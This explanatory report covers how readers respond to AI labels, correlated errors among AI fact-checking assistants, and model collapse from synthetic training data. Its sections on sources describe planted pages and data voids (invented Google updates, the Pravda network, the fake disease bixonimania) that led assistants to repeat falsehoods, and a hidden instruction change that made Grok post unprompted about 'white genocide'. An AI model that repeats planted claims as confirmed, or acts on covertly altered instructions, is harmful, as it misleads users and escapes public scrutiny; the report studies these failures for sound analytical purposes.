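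The AI label therefore didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. Without labels, true headlines scored 1.32 points higher for accuracy than false ones, and a label that lowers both by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged. Participants also rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human originals when neither had a label, so the label, not the writing, caused their later doubts.

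In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label had no significant effect when they said that AI had only improved the style, or had drafted the article from a journalist's sources. Participants who got no explanation reacted about as strongly as those who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. A single label for all AI text would therefore lead many readers to assume more automation than there was.

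Other studies of headlines found a similar pattern. Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) found in two experiments with 4,034 Americans that people were more likely to reject headlines attributed to AI, whether the headlines were true or false. In Britain, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

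Labels seem to matter less when a text gives reasons. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by almost ten percentage points on average, and it made little difference whether they were attributed to an expert AI, a human policy expert or no one. This may be because readers can judge an argument for themselves, whereas with only a headline they rely more on the label.

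Labels may protect readers least from persuasive writing that is wrong. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. An advance warning about AI lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly weaken the article's influence, while correcting the article's content did.

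Labels also affect the people who have to apply them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Disclosure therefore puts honest users of AI at a disadvantage to those who hide their use. This may help explain why so few American newspapers disclose their AI text.

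### What readers infer when a label is missing

A label on some items can change how people see the others. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with fact-checkers' warnings, which concern truth rather than origin. In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, half of the false headlines had a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But average ratings for untagged headlines rose slightly, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

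The second experiment used a much more noticeable red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true ones. The table shows how many headlines the 1,568 participants would consider sharing.

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
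| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the only stamp was "FALSE", 38.3% of participants thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check. Only 16.0% thought so when true headlines could get a stamp too, and unstamped headlines no longer benefited from having no stamp.

Participants had a good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. Each saw 16 true headlines and 16 false ones, and 12 of the false ones had stamps. An unstamped headline therefore had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% without stamps. The inference was sound for unstamped headlines as a group, but it also made the four false ones more credible.

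This can make a warning system do more harm than good. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines, false headlines will gain more credibility from missing tags than they lose from tags. They add that the effect may be smaller if people know that most headlines remain unchecked. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy.

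### A label that covers half of AI text

A missing AI label should affect readers differently, because it is evidence about a page's origin. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new pages contain AI text, half of those 400 carry a label, and no human-written page does. Suppose also that 10% of the AI pages and 5% of the human-written pages contain a serious error.

| Pages | Number | Share with AI text | Share with a serious error |
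|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 200 | 100% | 10% |
| Unlabelled | 800 | 25% | 6.25% |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 7% |

A reader who sees no label should lower their estimate of the chance that the page contains AI text from 40% to 25%. Their estimate of the chance of a serious error should fall only from 7% to 6.25%, and it wouldn't change at all if AI pages and human pages were equally accurate.

Altay and Gilardi tested almost exactly this case by showing one group labels on half of the AI headlines. The labels did not significantly change how readers rated the unlabelled headlines. Readers therefore responded to a missing label nearly as they should, at least for headlines.

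Their response to the label itself is harder to defend. Labelled AI headlines scored 0.14 points lower than unlabelled ones, or about 3% of the scale's range. The AI headlines in the experiment were true just as often as the human ones, so a well-informed reader would have ignored the label. A drop of about that size might be reasonable in the example above, where labelled pages have errors 3.75 percentage points more often than unlabelled ones, though the comparison is rough because a rating is not a probability.

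Readers may also rely too much on labels. Someone who hears that the law requires AI text to be labelled may conclude that a person wrote every unlabelled page, although a quarter of those pages in the example contain AI text. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study, found evidence of such overreliance with images. Labels made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims that came with labelled AI pictures.

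Knowing that AI text is around can also change how readers react. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, and most of the web is now a mix of human and AI text.

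### Mistaking a valid credential for a true story

A signature can lead readers to make the opposite mistake of trusting content too much because its provenance record is sound. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers of a provenance label can take a credible record as proof that the content is true. Similarly, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says that promotional material for Content Credentials has sometimes overstated what the technology does.

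Less is known about how credentials affect readers than about how AI labels on headlines do. Young and colleagues want user research to guide how software displays credentials, and they note that no guidance yet exists on how a signer's security level should affect the display. They suggest disclaimers for weakly secured devices, but only if research shows that people benefit from them. A crude display would help anyone attempting the reversal attacks they describe.

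### When knowing the origin helps a reader judge truth

A signal of origin is evidence about truth only if it appears at different rates on true and false items. In the example with 1,000 pages, 19% of accurate pages and 29% of inaccurate ones have a label. The likelihood ratio for accuracy is 0.68, so the label is weak evidence that a page is inaccurate. On a subject where AI pages are more accurate than human ones, the same label would be evidence that a page is accurate. Readers usually don't know which case applies, and they can't learn this from a general label.

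Origin matters much more when a text makes a claim about its author. A hotel review that begins "We stayed here in May" is false if a model invented it, even if it describes the rooms accurately. The same is true of a witness statement or a patient's account of a side effect. A watermark or a personhood credential helps readers decide whether to believe such texts, though neither proves that the author was there.

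A signature helps when it connects a text to a source whose record the reader knows. Suppose 95% of a newspaper's real reports are accurate, but one in ten articles circulating under its name is forged, and only 20% of the forgeries are accurate. A reader who can't tell them apart should expect 87.5% of the articles to be accurate. Among articles with a valid signature, the reader should expect 95% to be accurate. The signature doesn't help a reader who has never heard of the newspaper.

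For most factual claims, such as the safe dose of a painkiller, a reader will learn more by checking the claim itself than by finding out whether AI wrote it. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, labeling false headlines "False" reduced their credibility far more than labeling them as written by AI, and the "False" label did not significantly reduce belief in the true headlines beside them.

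## Whether one AI assistant can safely check for everyone

A reader who wants to check a claim can now ask an AI assistant, and most people choose among the same few. When a newspaper makes a mistake, its rivals can expose it. If nearly everyone relies on one assistant, or on several that make the same mistakes, a wrong answer may go unnoticed because nobody is checking in any other way. This fear combines several claims:

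- People will give up other ways of checking.
- Different assistants are wrong about the same things.
- Assistants rely on pages that AI systems wrote.
- Outsiders can plant false pages for assistants to find.
- The company that runs an assistant can change its answers for every user at once.
- Assistants take away the readers and income that pay for reporting.

People still check in other ways. Only 1% of the Reuters Institute's respondents call AI their main source of news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* adds that 20% of respondents trust news from chatbots, compared with 44% of those who use them for news. But many people get AI answers without choosing an assistant. Google puts AI Overviews above its search results, and Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* reports that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users by mid-2025.

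### How many checkers five assistants are worth

If a reader asks n assistants how likely a claim is to be true and averages their answers, the errors partly cancel out, unless all the answers are too high or all are too low. The correlation between two assistants' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

If each assistant's error has variance σ², the error of the average has variance

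σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent assistants, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers that n assistants are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five assistants with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent checkers.

| Assistants asked | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
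| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Any number, at most | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The bottom row is 1/ρ. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also concludes, adding AI judges can increase the independent evidence only up to a limit while their errors remain positively correlated.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct for each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1%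 of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings. But the same calculation gave 5.8 for human annotators, which suggests that ambiguity was not the main cause.

Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model were therefore equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, while ten different models were equivalent to 2.2.

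*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they estimated the chances of 568 events. Part of this comes from the measure. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would be wrong by the same amount each time. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the models probably do resemble each other more than people do. But 0.77 overstates how many mistakes they share.

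Better models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This is a rate of agreement, so it can't replace ρ in the formula. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Readers still gain from better models because they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are harder to catch by asking a second model.

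Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark other models' answers. The markers gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. An assistant that checks AI text may likewise confirm a mistake because it would have made the same one.

### When agreement between assistants means more

Agreement between AI models is much stronger evidence on some questions than on others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different developers were unanimously wrong on six of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Several of the science errors came from a convention the models shared, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six unanimous errors in only 46 questions from the same science test, but its four models included several versions of Claude.

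Agreement between two AI assistants is usually weaker evidence in fact-checking than in maths. A maths problem has countless possible wrong answers, so two assistants that make unrelated mistakes will rarely give the same one. Fact-checking is usually closer to answering a true-or-false question, where two assistants that are both wrong always agree because there is only one wrong answer.

Assistants often differ on real posts. *@Grok Is This True?* found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, while on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other called it false. In Wack and Warren's sample, counting only claims that could be resolved, Perplexity agreed with Grok on 84.2% of the claims Grok had judged true and 79.8% of those it had judged false. The gap between the studies is smaller than it looks, because Wack and Warren's percentages leave out unclear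 verdicts. If the first study also left out the third of posts on which the assistants only partly disagreed, its agreement rate would be about 79%.

Researchers can't tell from these rates alone how independent the assistants are. Suppose two assistants agree on 82% of true-or-false questions. If each is right 90% of the time, independent errors would produce that rate, because both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If each is right only 80% of the time, independent errors would produce agreement on only 68%, and 82% agreement would require a correlation of 0.44 between their errors. Researchers need to know the right answers to tell the two cases apart.

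A second opinion from another AI assistant is more informative when the two assistants' errors are independent. In the earlier example, an assistant confirmed 90% of true claims and 25% of false ones, so its confirmation raised the probability that a claim was true from 50% to 78%. Confirmation from a second assistant with the same record would raise that probability to 93% if their errors were independent, but only to 83% if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. Disagreement is useful in either case, because it shows the reader that at least one assistant is wrong and that the claim needs another kind of check.

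### How assistants choose their sources

Assistants can also make the same mistake because they read the same false report. After an assistant searches the web, software ranks and filters the results, and a page can reach the assistant without anyone checking whether it is true.

Assistants rely heavily on certain sites. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 17,211 citations from ten assistants and found that each assistant's 20 most cited sites supplied 20.5% to 70.8% of its citations. Many of the cited sites are well established. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that official, news and specialist sites made up 79% to 88% of citations, depending on the assistant.

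Different assistants seldom cite the same pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Copilot, and in about 87% of comparisons, two assistants cited no pages in common. This reduces the risk that one bad page will mislead them all, but it doesn't make their evidence independent, because different pages can repeat the same report.

Some of the pages that assistants cite are machine-written. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. That is lower than the estimates for new web pages, so the assistants do not seem to favour AI text, but they do not keep it out either.

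Ordinary search engines return AI text too. In *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) searched Bing for the titles of 2,000 how-to articles. Of the 10,232 sites in the results that had enough text to judge, about 10% were mainly machine-written, compared with 4.3% in a random sample from Common Crawl. They found no evidence that Bing ranked the machine-written sites lower.

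This comparison may make Bing look worse than it is, because the random sample went back to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Among sites that Common Crawl first visited in 2024 or 2025, the share of machine-written sites was also about 10%. Bing may therefore have returned machine-written sites simply because it returned recent ones.

### How a false claim can become its own source

In 2025, the search consultant Lily Ray asked Perplexity for the latest news about search engines. The answer described a "Perspectives" update that Google had supposedly made to its rankings that September. There had been no such update. Ray's account in Search Engine Journal traces how the story spread:

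1. AI-generated articles on the blogs of search-marketing agencies described the invented update.
2. Perplexity found two of these articles and cited them in its answer to Ray.
3. The story appeared on more websites.
4. ChatGPT and Google's AI search tools also described the update as real, and were still doing so in 2026.

The sourcing becomes circular when a website takes the story from an assistant's answer and another assistant then cites that website. Ray theorizes that automated sites copy such stories from one another and that assistants wrongly treat the repetition as agreement. Her account does not establish which later sites, if any, used an assistant's answer and which copied another blog. Either way, the later pages add no evidence that the update happened.

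In January 2026, Ray tested how little support a false story needs. She published an AI-generated article on her own site about another update that never happened, claiming that Google had approved it over leftover pizza. Google's AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours, although hers was the only site making the claim. ChatGPT repeated it too, but added that the story did not match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to spread it.

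One company's AI can also become a source for another's. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model. ChatGPT and Claude have since cited its articles, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, and so have Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's assistant, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Grokipedia was still a minor source overall. But if it contains an error, a reader who finds that error in both Grok and ChatGPT may think two companies have confirmed it independently.

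This feedback may also reduce the variety of answers. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports simulations by Graphite in which AI search tools that relied on AI-written reference material became more likely to make the same recommendations. Graphite sells advice on how to appear in AI answers, and its simulations do not show how much this has happened on the real web.

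### Planted sources and subjects that few people cover

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Nukta. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that researchers suspected the network of trying to influence chatbots instead of human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. Nukta reports that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 33% of the time.

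*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found much less. Its researchers tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. They saw little evidence of successful manipulation and thought the failures occurred mainly in data voids, which are subjects with little reliable information.

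Ridl argues that the two results are compatible. NewsGuard asked about falsehoods that the network itself had promoted, and reliable outlets may never have covered some of them. NewsGuard also hasn't fully disclosed its method, while the other team published theirs in detail. Neither test can easily show that the network caused a wrong answer, because the network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and a chatbot could have found the same claim elsewhere.

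Later experiments support the explanation based on data voids. Liu and colleagues published posts about a concept they had invented, and eight of ten assistants cited them within a week. Nothing else on the web mentioned the concept, so the assistants had no reliable source to prefer. Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone could change an assistant's answers on any subject at will.

Assistants from different companies can make the same mistake in a data void. Researchers in Sweden invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online in early 2024. The papers contained obvious jokes, and one said it was entirely made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists then cited the fake papers in their own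 work. These models are now old, but the assistants in Liu and colleagues' 2026 study had the same weakness.

An assistant can therefore check the distance to the moon more safely than a rumour that began this morning. But people are most likely to want a check on a claim they haven't seen before. An answer such as "I found only one source for this" would help them more than a confident verdict.

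### What the company behind an assistant can change

The company that runs an assistant can add standing instructions to every conversation, and users normally don't see them. In May 2025, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. If so, the change affected people all over X.

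A newspaper owner can also order a change that reaches every reader, but those readers all see the same article, and a rival can quote it. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, often in a private conversation. People noticed the change to Grok quickly because the posts were public and plainly out of place. A slight bias on one subject would be harder to find, since users expect answers to vary. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found inaccurate and conflicting answers from Grok during that war, with no suggestion that anyone had tampered with it.

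Users may also not notice when a company stops doing something. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia's system for handling proposed edits had stopped without an announcement. A reader who relied on that process to correct mistakes could have kept doing so for months.

Partisan distrust limits any one company's influence over the public. In the survey experiment for *@Grok Is This True?*, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them, and on X the two parties' supporters tended to use different assistants. Yet Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. If each side trusts only its own assistant, a single failure is less likely to mislead the whole country, but the two sides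 lose a source they both accept.

### What happens to the reporting that assistants use

Assistants depend on people who find things out, and those people need income. The Decoder reports that only 4% of the Reuters Institute's respondents say they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. This exaggerates the difference, because far fewer people use chatbots for news.

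These are also people's own estimates of their habits, and they don't measure visits or income. The effect on a publisher depends on how it earns money. Suppose a local newspaper gets half its income from website advertising and 60% of its page views from search. If assistants answer a third of those searches and the readers never visit, the newspaper loses 20% of its page views and 10% of its income. A newspaper that relies on subscriptions would lose less at first, though it might have more trouble attracting new subscribers.

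If the local newspaper then stops sending a reporter to council meetings, assistants will have no independent account of what the council decided, and may have only the council's press release or an anonymous blog. Lost income can thus create new data voids. It also weakens the newspaper's incentive to stay honest, as in the repeated game.

Volunteer checking may shrink too. Community Notes activity fell after Grok's launch, which is consistent with this, although Indicator reports that the programme was already declining.

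### Whether the proposed remedies would help

Asking several assistants is the simplest precaution, and it works best when they disagree. A BBC journalist published a false article that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Google's AI tools and ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Claude did not. When assistants share the same errors, better methods of combining their verdicts help little. The established methods Kohli tested for weighting the nine models' votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

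A different kind of checker can add more than several similar ones. If an assistant's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with those of an equally accurate human fact-checker, together they are worth 1.7 independent checkers. Five assistants whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another are worth less than that. The correlation between assistants and people may be higher than 0.2, because models learn from human writing and reproduce human mistakes. An official record or a witness could be more independent still.

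Readers can make this kind of check when sources are visible, but only if the sources support the answer. Search Engine Journal describes a test by the New York Times in which 91% of Google's AI Overviews were accurate. Of the accurate answers, 56% linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% with an earlier model. If an assistant quoted the relevant passage beside each claim, readers could see such mismatches more easily, but they would also have less reason to visit the publisher's site.

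Curating evidence can keep out known propaganda. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). An assistant that searches the web needs to filter its results too, because it can find pages that its model never saw in training. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, curated summaries greatly improved models' verdicts. But whoever curates the evidence becomes a trust anchor, and if every assistant uses the same evidence, they will all repeat its mistakes.

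Outside audits can find failures that individual users miss. In May 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news. A test this small could easily miss a change in how an assistant treats one subject. If a company biased the answers to one question in a hundred, ten random questions would have only about a 10% chance of including an affected one. An auditor would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the bias. Auditors could also publish which assistants failed on the same claims, so that readers could see how much it helps to check with a second assistant.

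Assistants could also check the signatures that publishers attach to their articles, since they often download whole pages with the signatures intact. This would help an assistant reject an article forged in a newspaper's name. But the Pravda network could still sign its own articles, so the assistant would need a reason to prefer one signer to another. *Trust Busters*, an opinion essay, warns that machines might favour famous news organisations and ignore everyone else.

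The essay also describes a plan by Sannuta Raghu to attach sourcing information to individual sentences in news reports. If ten websites copied a sentence with its sourcing information, an assistant could trace all ten to one report and count them as one source. Sites that removed the information would still look like separate sources, so an assistant would have to give little weight to claims whose origin it can't trace. That rule would have discounted the blogs that invented the "Perspectives" update, but also an honest witness who posts without sourcing information.

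## Whether models trained on model output lose accuracy and variety

AI companies collect web pages to train their models, and those pages now include text that earlier models wrote. Errors and omissions in one generation of models can pass into the next. Researchers call training data that a model produced "synthetic data" and the resulting loss of quality or variety "model collapse".

### The simplest case

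The mechanism is easiest to see with a bell curve in place of a language model. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. A model here is an estimate of these two numbers. The first model is fitted to the measured heights of n people. Its mean is their average height, x̄, and its variance is their average squared distance from x̄. These are the maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the measurements most probable. The second model is fitted to n heights drawn at random from the first curve instead of new measurements, and each later model is fitted in the same way to draws from the one before it.

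The estimated variance is slightly too small on average, because x̄ lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. For any sample,

average of (x − x̄)² = average of (x − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right is σ² on average. The second is σ²/n on average, because that is the variance of the mean of n independent values. So

expected variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

Each later generation repeats the calculation with the previous estimate in place of σ², so the expected variance after k generations is σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 37% of σ². The mean also drifts, and its expected squared error grows to 63% of σ², equal to the expected loss of variance.

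The 37% is an average over many runs, and a few runs with unusually wide curves raise it. In the median run, about 13% is left. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied the usual correction, which divides by n − 1 instead of n. It keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. Factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but applying both leaves 0.75 of the original variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore proposes defining collapse by the chance that a single chain of models fails, not by the average.

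### Keeping the old data

Now suppose each generation keeps all the earlier data and adds n new values from the latest curve. Just before step k, the pool has mean m and variance v. The new values scatter around m with variance v, so the enlarged pool still has an expected squared distance of v from m. But its mean has moved. The new batch makes up 1/k of the pool, so the mean moves by 1/k of the gap between the batch's average and m. That gap has an expected square of v/n, so the move has an expected square of v/(nk²). Subtracting this, as before, gives

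expected variance at step k = v × (1 − 1/(nk²))

The losses now shrink so quickly that their total is limited. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of the original variance that remains after infinitely many generations as sin(π/√n) / (π/√n), which is 98.4% when n = 100.

A third possibility is to discard the old data but draw a bigger synthetic sample each time, with 100 values in the first generation, 200 in the second and so on. The factor at step k is then 1 − 1/(nk). The variance still shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the samples would have to grow faster than linearly to prevent this.

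| Expected variance left (n = 100) | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data discarded, same sample size | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Old data discarded, growing sample | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Old data kept | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

### Why rare words disappear first

Real training sets are enormous, which slows the overall loss of variance but doesn't protect rare items. If each generation discarded the earlier data and trained on a million new values, half of the variance would remain after almost 700,000 generations.

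Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that only copies word frequencies. If one generation's sample leaves out a word, no later generation can produce it. A word that occurs c times in the original text has a chance of about 1 − e^(−cg) of surviving. Here g is 1 after one generation, and each further generation replaces g with 1 − e^(−g).

| Times in the original text | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
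|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

The formula does not include the size of the whole text, so a bigger collection helps a rare word only if the word occurs in it more often. The same would apply to a fact that only one local newspaper reported. A real language model may do better, because it can work out some things from related text, or worse, if it favours common wording.

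### Experiments with language models

The best-known experiment comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block of 64 in the articles, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations.

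The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts real text, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations of the model trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the originals, the loss was minor.

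The later models wrote more of the text that the first model was likely to write, along with some that it would never have written. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues had the models look for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, which probably made variety disappear faster. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that error grew faster when the settings favoured likely words.

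One study mainly compared discarding old data with keeping it. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Error on the original kind of story rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones in the next model's training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

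The models that kept old data also had more to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a third set of models on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original stories therefore helped beyond the effect of having more data.

Their results with pictures of faces were less reassuring. Keeping the old pictures greatly slowed the damage, but error still rose gradually, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

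To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had shown that error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one discards the old data. If generations keep it, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first batch. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, which limits the error to about 1.64 times that of the first model. The bell curve gives nearly the same ratio, with the expected squared error of its mean rising from 1% of σ² after the first generation to 1.64% in the long run. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how widely this limit applies.

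Training on an ever-growing pool of data requires ever more computing power, so Kazdan and colleagues tested models that each trained on a fixed-size sample of all the data accumulated so far. These models had higher error than models trained on the full pool, but their error usually levelled off. When the researchers discarded old data instead, error kept rising.

They also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on varying amounts of real and synthetic answers. Adding about as many synthetic answers as real ones helped when there were 1,024 real answers or fewer, but adding synthetic answers almost always hurt when there were more.

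GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories used as real data in these experiments. "Real data" here means whatever the first model was trained to imitate, and "error" means failing to imitate it. A model that perfectly imitated a web full of mistakes would therefore score well and still give people wrong answers.

### How a small synthetic share can limit progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that synthetic data can stop a model from improving even if it makes up only 1% of the training set. They also used regression, but they assumed that the synthetic data follow a rule that is wrong in a fixed way. For large datasets, the error is approximately

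error = σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of quantities the model has to learn, n is the number of examples, p is the share of the data that is synthetic, and c² measures how wrong the synthetic rule is. More data reduce the first term but not the second.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100. With a 1% synthetic share, the second term is 0.0001, and the first term falls to that level only after a million examples. With a 10% share, the second term is 0.01, which the first reaches after 10,000 examples. A 1% share therefore sets a limit, but a very low one. The limit rises with the square of the share, so it is 100 times higher at 10% than at 1%.

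Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models, small language models from OpenAI, on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. With even moderate amounts of synthetic text, the models improved more slowly as the training data grew. The team expected the improvement to stop eventually, but it had not yet done so.

### Eight meanings of one term

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under three of them, a model collapses if its error rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Under four others, it collapses if the variance of its output shrinks to nothing, whole categories merge or vanish, rare cases disappear, or cases that never existed appear. The eighth definition is that extra data bring smaller gains than they used to.

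Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error will not grow catastrophically or without limit, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. They do expect models to lose some rare material, and think the gains from extra data may change. Several of them also worked on the two studies that favoured keeping old data, so they were partly judging their own assumptions. Still, their main criticism of the early experiments is sound, because developers don't delete all existing data each time they train a model.

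### Mixing new human text with machine text

Most of these studies began with one batch of real data and never added more, although people keep writing new text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied the bell curve again, but added an unlabelled mixture of real and generated values at each step. They proved that the estimates approach the true values as long as any fixed share of each new batch is real. The share can even shrink towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough.

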